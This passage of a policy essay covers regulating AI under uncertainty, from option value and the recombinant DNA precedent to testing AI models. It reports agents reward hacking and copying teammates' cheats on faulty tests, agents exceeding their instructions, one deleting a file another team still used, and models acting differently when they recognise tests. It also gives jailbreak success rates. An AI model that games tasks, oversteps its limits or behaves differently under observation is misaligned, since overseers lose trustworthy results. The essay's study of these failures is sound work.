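He calls the most extreme of these gains "miracles", which have a low or unknown probability and an enormous payoff. A rule that takes account of unlikely disasters but not unlikely miracles is lopsided. Suppose there is a third possible outcome, in which the AI system leads to medical discoveries worth $2,000 billion under open release and nothing under a ban. Maximin still favors the ban, because it ranks options only by their worst cases.

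The possibility of a miracle does affect the choice under minimax regret, depending on how much of the benefit the safeguards would preserve. If staged access would still deliver $1,900 billion, its largest regret is $100 billion, compared with $1,000 billion for open release and $2,000 billion for the ban, so it remains the best choice. If the safeguards blocked so much research that staged access delivered only $800 billion, its regret would rise to $1,200 billion and open release would become the best choice. The possibility of a miracle is therefore a strong argument against a ban and against safeguards that prevent valuable work, but a weak one against safeguards that preserve most of the benefit.

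Even a temporary delay can do serious harm, because some people will die before the benefit arrives. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If an AI system would lead to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 600,000 deaths that the treatments would have prevented. A government might still accept that loss to avoid a real chance of human extinction, but the loss would not be small.

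## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting for evidence

A delay causes a smaller net loss if officials learn something from it. If a regulator restricts a system for a year and finds that it is safe, the regulator can then allow its release, and only part of that year's benefits will have been lost. A regulator that allows an irreversible step at the start may learn the same facts too late to act on them. A comparison of options reflects this difference only if waiting and deciding later is one of the options.

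### What an open option is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. A country that keeps a forest can still clear it later, but it can't get the old forest back once it has cleared it. Arrow and Fisher showed that when better information is expected, preservation has an extra value beyond its expected benefits. They called this quasi-option value, now often shortened to *option value*. The same year, the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result, showing that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average and treat that average as certain will take irreversible steps too often.

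Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer could publish the weights of a new model. If the model is safe, open weights yield benefits of 10 a year for five years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case open weights cause a total loss of 200, no matter when the developer releases them. Restricted access through the developer's own computers yields 6 a year whether or not the model is dangerous.

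| Policy | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 50 | −200 | 25 |
| Restrict access for all five years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict for one year, learn the truth, then choose | 46 | 30 | 44.4 |

Under the third policy, the regulator gets 6 in the first year. If the model proves safe, four years of open weights add 40, and if it proves dangerous, four more years of restricted access add 24. The expected value is 6 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 24 = 44.4, which is 14.4 more than restricting access throughout.

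That gain comes entirely from learning. If officials know no more after a year, releasing the weights for the remaining four years is worth 16 (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200) and continued restriction is worth 24, so they will keep restricting access and the total falls back to 30.

Real tests are somewhere in between. If a year of testing would expose half of all dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 5%. Release would then be worthwhile, but the whole policy would be worth only 33.2. If the tests would expose fewer than about 36% of dangerous models, even a clean result would not justify release, so testing would add nothing.

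The chance to learn also lowers the probability of danger at which a regulator should restrict a capability. If the only options are to release it at once or restrict it for five years, the regulator should restrict it when that probability is above 8%. If the regulator can restrict it for a year and learn whether it is dangerous, the threshold falls to about 1.7%.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

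Sunstein examined the legal use of this idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He accepts that governments should sometimes pay to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. But he points out that "irreversible" can describe almost anything, since time runs in only one direction. Irreversibility matters only when the loss is also serious, and either choice in a decision can cause a serious, irreversible loss. A country that delays cutting greenhouse gases may lose a glacier for good, but one that cuts them early can't recover the money it spent on equipment if the threat turns out to be smaller than expected.

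Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and so are the deaths that earlier access to a treatment would have prevented. Nuclear power may be a large-scale example of irreversible harm from regulation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy could have prevented, and it blames regulation for making nuclear energy expensive. The estimate depends on how much regulation added to the cost, which is disputed, but anyone who counts the deaths from reactor accidents should count these as well.

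In the example, the restricted year already gives up benefits of 4 if the model is safe. Waiting is worth 44.4 and immediate release 25, so immediate release would be better if the delay also did permanent harm worth more than 19.4. Waiting may also be worth less than it seems if someone else can make the restriction ineffective. If a foreign developer is about to publish equally capable weights, a year of restriction at home loses some of the benefit and prevents little of the harm.

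A step that officials can legally reverse may still become hard to undo in practice. Once companies have built products around a model and people rely on those products at work, withdrawing the model harms those people, and they will object. Ephedra was already on sale when the FDA proposed restricting it, and the ban came seven years later. Restrictions can last for similar reasons. Established firms may come to like a licence that keeps out competitors, and an agency may come to depend on administering it. Winter and Bullock describe regulatory regimes as "stickier" than people expect, so a ban that its supporters call temporary may outlast the doubts that justified it.

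### What Circular A-4 says about deferral

Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is the official guidance for American agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, and it includes advice on waiting for evidence. The version in force dates from 17 September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but President Trump ordered its return in *Executive Order 14192* (2025), and OMB reinstated it that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

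Under the 2003 circular, an agency that lacks data may include deferring its decision among the alternatives it analyses. If waiting will reduce the uncertainty and some of the rule's costs are irreversible, the agency should count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting now. It must also weigh the burdens of delay, including any harm to health, safety and the environment.

The advice follows the same theory as the five-year example, but here the agency defers the rule, and the product usually stays on the market in the meantime. Waiting makes sense when the rule would force factories to buy expensive equipment and the pollution does little lasting damage before the rule arrives. With open weights, deferring the rule may allow a developer to release the weights, which nobody can undo. The circular's instruction to weigh the harm from delay covers this case, but an agency that read the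 passage only as a reason to wait would reach the wrong answer.

The same executive order also makes waiting more expensive. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits this. An official who postpones a rule in the belief that the agency can always act later therefore has to allow for the ten repeals. (The order exempts national security regulations, which might include some rules on AI.)

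### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

Biologists faced a choice of this kind in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. This had never happened, and nobody could say how likely it was.

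At a January 1973 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, Francis Black of Yale University was already warning that safety measures would use up grant money and slow cancer research. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he said that anyone who believed in that research ought "to accept some risk".

That June, scientists at another conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. In 1974 the academy's panel asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety rules, and it called for an international conference. The pause was voluntary and, according to *Trust in Science*, covered only two types of experiment: putting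 genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance into self-replicating DNA, and joining self-replicating DNA to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab.

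NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and any deliberate release of the altered organisms into the environment. They assigned other experiments to four levels of physical containment. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as ranging from ordinary laboratory precautions at P-1 to ultrasecure facilities at P-4 for work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells. At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

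Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, later wrote that within six months the rules clearly needed revising. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to start an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, and they stayed practically frozen for thirty months, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Researchers needed NIH approval for every change to a project under way. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all of it.

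Another lawsuit tried to block an experiment that would test the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned to put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and expose mice to the bacteria. In March 1978 a court refused to stop them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The result was reassuring, though it covered only one virus and a weakened bacterial host.

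NIH had already relaxed its rules by the time Rowe and Martin's team published in 1979. The revision relied mainly on existing knowledge that the first drafters had overlooked. Specialists had reviewed the evidence on K-12 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, and virologists met at Ascot in England the following January. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment level for others, and let anyone propose further changes. NIH had to publish each proposal at least thirty days before an open committee meeting, and the director made the final decision. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* adds that the new guidelines suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

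From then on, NIH relaxed the rules quickly. About 80% of studies used K-12, and NIH lowered the containment requirements for many of them in January 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with that strain from the guidelines. Two scientists proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Johnson reported that year that many people now thought the early risk estimates had been exaggerated.

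That does not make the first precautions a mistake. In the five-year example, the restricted year is still the best policy even though it proves unnecessary nine times out of ten. The strict rules also did not stop all useful work. Researchers made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it in 1982. The thirty months without revision are harder to defend, because for most of that time officials knew enough to relax the rules but had no agreed way to do it. Fredrickson complained of "dangerous overreaction" by others but still thought that scientists facing an uncertain risk should begin with caution.

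### Why the strict rules were temporary

NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules largely because researchers could answer the main question without taking the risk they feared. They could study infection in mice in a sealed laboratory. They could also combine their results, because most of them used the same strain, which changed little from year to year. If many of the mice had fallen ill, NIH would have had good reason to keep its strictest rules.

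AI developers can also test a model before release, but their results go out of date sooner. Evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe to release in July 2026 would have been of little use in judging the more capable GPT-6 Astra two months later. Testers can reuse their methods and some of their findings, but AI has no equivalent of K-12, a single host that most of the field uses for years. Tests also miss some dangerous models, which makes waiting for the results less valuable.

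The rules were also easier to change because NIH could revise its guidelines without an act of Congress. None of the twelve bills passed, and a statute with fixed containment levels might have lasted much longer. The American federal scheme for AI can also be changed without Congress because it rests on an executive order. But NIH had to discuss each proposed change in public from 1979, whereas the AI scheme's tests and thresholds are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a restriction ended because of new evidence or for some other reason.

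NIH also paid for most of the research and could withhold the money, so it had little trouble getting scientists to comply while it worked out what to do. AI companies pay for their own work, compete with one another, and operate in several countries, so no single funder can hold all of them back. But they have plenty of money for safety research and, like the biologists, a strong reason to produce evidence that would end a restriction.

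The 1976 guidelines banned deliberate release so that researchers could learn about the organisms before anyone took an irreversible step. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers meets this condition fairly well, but one that publishes the weights does not, even if it promises to study the model afterwards.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and possible protections emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt policies that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to the risks.

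This description is accurate, but it makes acting and waiting look more opposed than they are. The restricted year in the example is an action taken to get evidence. NIH likewise restricted research while learning from it. How quickly evidence emerges depends partly on what governments require and pay for. Acting and waiting still conflict when the evidence can come only from wide use.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to demanding a high standard of proof before any regulation. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. Researchers also find it easier to document harms that are measurable and have happened before, so a strict standard tends to neglect other harms. For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. Casper and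 colleagues want the first AI rules to help people find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules, many of which involve disclosure or outside scrutiny.

Their history starts from cases in which the suspected harm turned out to be real, so it is open to the same objection as Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms. An industry facing a false accusation would also ask for more evidence. The biologists who called the dangers of recombinant DNA conjectural had an interest in saying so, and they were largely right. The tobacco example is a good reason not to let companies decide how much evidence is enough, but it can't show how dangerous AI is. A rule that only requires gathering evidence also doesn't settle what a developer may do before the results arrive.

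### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both defaults in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when the technology improves fast. That would leave time to adapt. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover when something unexpected goes wrong.

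"AI as Normal Technology" is sceptical of restricting access to models. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so the paper argues that email filters and other defences outside the model are a better place to stop the fraud. Limiting powerful models to a few companies could also make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies' protections.

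In the five-year example, suppose better defences cut the loss from a dangerous model from 200 to 100. Releasing the weights immediately would then be worth 35, which is more than restricting access for all five years but less than restricting it for one year and learning whether the model is dangerous. Delay is therefore still useful alongside better defences, which matter most when testing is poor or when someone else is likely to release a similar model anyway.

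Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, agrees that governments neglect resilience but raises two objections. The first is that nobody has enough reason to pay for resilience. The benefits go to everyone, while the costs fall on whoever slows a product or maintains spare capacity, so companies will tend to leave the job to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments where players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapsed when they did not know how large the fund had to be, even though they understood what was at stake.

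The other, more serious objection concerns time. Nuclear regulators and public health officials built their emergency systems over decades, often after accidents or epidemics. If AI failures become more severe and leave less time to respond, learning from them may be too dangerous or too slow. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that rapid progress on tests does not prove rapid adoption, but an attacker can use a new model without waiting for a whole industry to reorganise.

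Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in a given event and what resources they would use. Some might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Officials could use the registry to see where two plans conflict or where everyone is relying on someone else. They could not use it to tell whether a plan works, and nobody has tried such a registry for AI. Mengesha holds that prevention should still come first for risks to human survival, where there might be no recovery.

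### Redress after harm

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Risk management depends on people being able to list the possible outcomes in advance. Howell argues that this is impossible for generative AI, because people will use it in changing circumstances that they don't fully understand. No set of precautions can prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and she favours rules for particular uses over general rules for models, along with ways to compensate people after they are harmed. She considers insurance a more promising basis than risk management.

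This approach has clear advantages for ordinary harms. A rule about AI in hiring can draw on what officials already know about hiring, and a rejected applicant can bring a claim against an identifiable employer. Users also keep the benefits of a product while courts handle the cases in which it fails.

But Howell's argument about uncertainty applies to insurance too. If nobody can know the outcomes in advance, insurers can't price them, and they usually cap payouts or exclude the risk from coverage. Redress also requires someone who can pay. If a company with $50 billion in assets causes a $1 trillion loss, its victims can recover at most 5% of the loss, and the company had little financial reason to guard against the other 95%. With open weights, victims may never find the person who misused the model. And rules for particular uses do little to stop criminals, who don't intend to follow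 them.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock would postpone most substantive regulation but start preparing for it at once. They address people who think AI may, within ten years, change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that a completely free market would then be untenable, because a technology with large military uses will need some government oversight, just as nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They also think a strict precautionary rule would be a mistake, because AI might prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one. They admit that nobody can prove which effect is larger and rely on the rough observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

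So they want governments to hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers and collect information from developers. They also favour definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage and veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

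Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on all this. If a $50 million programme has a 5% chance of improving the outcome by $1 trillion, its expected benefit is $50 billion, a thousand times its cost. These figures are invented to illustrate their reasoning, which holds as long as the programme wastes only money in the other 95% of cases. It would fail if the programme could also do harm on a similar scale, for example if a badly designed agency blocked valuable research. Winter and Bullock recognise this danger and want to avoid policies that put a real burden on innovation.

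The best objection is that they protect the government's options better than society's. An agency can spend a year hiring excellent staff while a developer publishes model weights that nobody can take back. In the five-year example, the agency would then learn the truth but still face an expected value of 25, unless its new staff could reduce the damage. Winter and Bullock themselves note that releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal in the United States and might have caused significant harm.

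One possible remedy is an "if-then" rule, a type of rule that Winter and Bullock support and that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. Such a rule could require a developer to keep a model's weights private for a fixed period if the model passes a threshold for dangerous capability. The restriction could then lapse unless testers found a reason to extend it. Most models would never trigger the rule, but it would impose some cost on developers, so it goes further than the nearly free measures that Winter and Bullock prefer. Its effectiveness would also depend on the quality of the tests that trigger it.

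## Typical behaviour and worst-case capability in tests of AI models

The effect of a rule that restricts a model only when testers find something dangerous depends on what the testers measure. They can give the model ordinary tasks and count how often it misbehaves, or they can try as hard as possible to draw out its most dangerous capabilities. The results can differ widely, because a model that almost never misbehaves on ordinary tasks may still be able to write a working cyberattack for someone who finds the right way to ask.

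### Capability and propensity

Researchers use *propensity* to mean a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or breaking rules (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of *capability*, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something when it "tried". Under this definition, a model that always refuses to explain how to make a poison may still have the capability to do so.

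*Elicited capability* is the most that determined testers can get a model to do. To find it, they may use a version without safeguards, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it attempt the same task many times and have specialists write the instructions. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic used a "helpful only" version, without safeguards, in part of its safety analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. Such effort matters because what a model can do depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software. For the same reason, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues want assessors to look beyond the uses a developer intends (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

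Even determined testing shows only the minimum a model can do, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It also recommends separately measuring propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, because an ability does harm only if someone or something uses it. Neither measurement can replace the other. Across the models in *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between general ability and safe behaviour was only about 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

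Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model so far "by essentially all available measures". It also warned that the model's rare bad actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if models cheat no more often. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

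### Faults too rare for a test to show

If a model has a fault that appears in 1 of every 100,000 runs, there is a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) that it will not appear in 1,000 tests. If people run the model ten million times a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, assuming the runs are independent and the tests resemble real use.

| True rate of the fault | Chance that 1,000 tests reveal it | Occurrences in 10 million runs a day |
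|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | One every 100 days |

By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 fault at least once. A hundred such faults a day would be a nuisance if each produced a wrong recipe, but a serious problem if each deleted a company's database.

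OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted instances of 20 types of misbehaviour. Models sometimes recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, and this method avoids that problem.

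The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software environment, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it was more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

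The simulation also has a limit that better engineering would not remove. The team expected to detect a new type of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. At ten million replies a day, a fault just below that rate would occur almost 300 times a day. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests crucial for rare, severe failures.

Another approach is to estimate rates that are too low to observe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually produces a harmless one. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most effective of 10 questions produces a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts, the most effective of 100 does so once in 10,000, and the most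 effective of 1,000 does so once in 100. The number of zeros halves with each tenfold increase in questions. If the pattern continues, the most effective of 10,000 questions will produce a harmful answer one time in ten, and the most effective of 100,000 about one time in three.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for risks that nobody has yet observed, but they assume that later questions resemble the test questions. A real attacker can learn from each failure and change tactics.

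A model may also fail on a harmless request by chance, because it chooses its words and actions partly at random. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often this happens by altering the model to make the failure common, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model fails in one run out of ten, and each failing output is ten million times as likely as before, the original model fails about once in 100 million runs. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, but only with small models. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average.

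Even a rough estimate of how often a model fails could be very useful to a regulator. Finding a jailbreak proves that a failure is possible, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it does not show how often the failure will happen.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports test results for many models. One test measures *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The published rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

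The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. With a range this wide, a regulator can't assume one typical rate for all current models. Small differences mean less, since the true figure for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. (Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.)

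An average over scenarios can hide which scenarios are dangerous. A model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second model would be safer for most customers but much worse for anyone whose work resembled that one scenario. Counts of cheating may also be too low. AISI uses an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

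Gray Swan separately measures how well safeguards resist deliberate attempts to get past them. For biological misuse, a single attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.9% chance of success. For a determined attacker, that rate matters less than the number of attempts the developer allows. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

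Testing for maximum capability can itself be risky. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see how much the agents could do. Some instructions contained mistakes, but some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. AISI had no system built specifically to monitor the test in real time.

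### Agents in groups

Most published rates describe a model working alone, but companies increasingly use many agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

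When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The rate for a single agent is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69% (1 − 0.93^16), and if the system accepts that cheat and shows it to the other agents, most of them are likely to copy it.

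An AI reviewer did less to prevent cheating than warnings from honest agents did. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first cheat appeared if the honest agents posted no warnings, and 12% if they did. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

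Imitation did not cause all of the increase. A single sentence telling agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Cheating also did not always last, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on their second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in real use.

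Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that showed it an accepted cheat. The same model cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so a perfect score in one set-up doesn't guarantee one in another. According to Vaid, other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, examines three cases, including the Hugging Face break-in that the independent evaluator METR (2026) investigated. Anderson concludes that groups of agents often lack the safety properties of their individual members. Regulators who want to know how a model will behave in a team therefore need tests of teams.

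### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Two companies have dealt with incomplete tests by assuming that a dangerous capability is present. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The threshold in this case was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This rule is a worst-case default, and its departure standard is the evidence needed to show that a model is below the threshold.

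Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models on biology tests. In a small trial, people who used it to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic thought this result was close enough to its threshold for stricter protections that it could not rule out the danger. It added filters that block answers about such weapons and made the model's weights harder to steal. On the day it released Opus 4, it also released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections, so the stricter ones did not apply automatically to every new model.

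OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but was taking a precautionary approach. Like Anthropic, it released the model with extra safeguards.

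In both cases, the worst-case default did fairly little harm because customers still got the product. Some legitimate biologists probably had harmless questions blocked, but a ban would have deprived users of far more. The weakness is that each company set its own threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided whether the results met the standard. By contrast, chemical companies had to persuade EPA, an outside body, that a chemical was safer than the agency had assumed.

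Anthropic has since changed its approach. Under the third version of its policy, it regularly publishes Risk Reports, and when it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model's capabilities and propensities affect the latest report. For Mythos Preview, it judged that its safeguards made the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Outsiders learn more from this kind of assessment than from a statement that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, because it takes safeguards into account, but it also relies more on the company's judgement.

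In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as conceding that, on a very literal reading of the new threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already give weapon makers "significant help", because they make people more productive in general. Anthropic said this reading did not match the dangers the policy was about. That is reasonable, since a search engine also makes people more productive. But a company that interprets its own threshold after building the model can choose a reading under which the model passes.

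OpenAI still sorts models into levels, including High and Critical. The method worked for GPT-6 Astra, which reached the level that OpenAI had been unable to rule out.

### Two withheld models

Developers occasionally go further and withhold a model from the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

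Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly those that maintain important software. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These organisations could use it to find and repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's general caution in 2019 with Anthropic's response to a specific danger. He considers GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was reasonable at the time, because nobody knew what effects cheap machine-written text would have. OpenAI was waiting to see how society would react, which laboratory tests could not show, but two researchers at Brown University published their own version of the full model in August 2019, before OpenAI released its own. Anthropic's delay gave its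 partners time to repair flaws, and each repair made a later release somewhat safer.

Anthropic withheld the model even though, by its own account, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. Mowshowitz found it alarming that the policy had missed the danger that worried the company most. A list of thresholds covers only the dangers its writers chose to include, so in this case the public depended on Anthropic's willingness to do more than its policy required.

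By June, Anthropic had released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In November it released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The company no longer has to choose one level of access for everybody, although this works only while it keeps the weights private.

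Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that people recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. As models became better at finding flaws, the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

The steady share suggests that most of the additional flaws did not lead to attacks, which is some evidence against the fear that every newly discovered flaw would be exploited. But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, roughly twice as many as were exploited the year before. The figures also leave out undetected attacks and don't show how much damage each attack did, and a single flaw in widely used software can matter more than a thousand others. They also don't show whether withholding Mythos Preview helped.

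### Trials with novices

In biology, researchers can test part of the worst-case assumption by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. Early trials used written tasks. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students in which participants with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. The later trial with Opus 4 found a much larger difference. Anthropic then had people write a laboratory procedure for a difficult but already published virus. According to Mowshowitz, participants made about ten critical errors without AI, five with an earlier Claude model and four with Mythos Preview.

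One critical error is enough to ruin such a procedure. Mowshowitz estimates that if attempts average four errors, about 2% would have none. This follows if errors occur independently, since the chance of zero errors is then e^(−4), or 1.8%. He acknowledges that the chance could be zero if everyone makes the same error at the same difficult step. The average alone can't show whether errors are independent or shared in this way.

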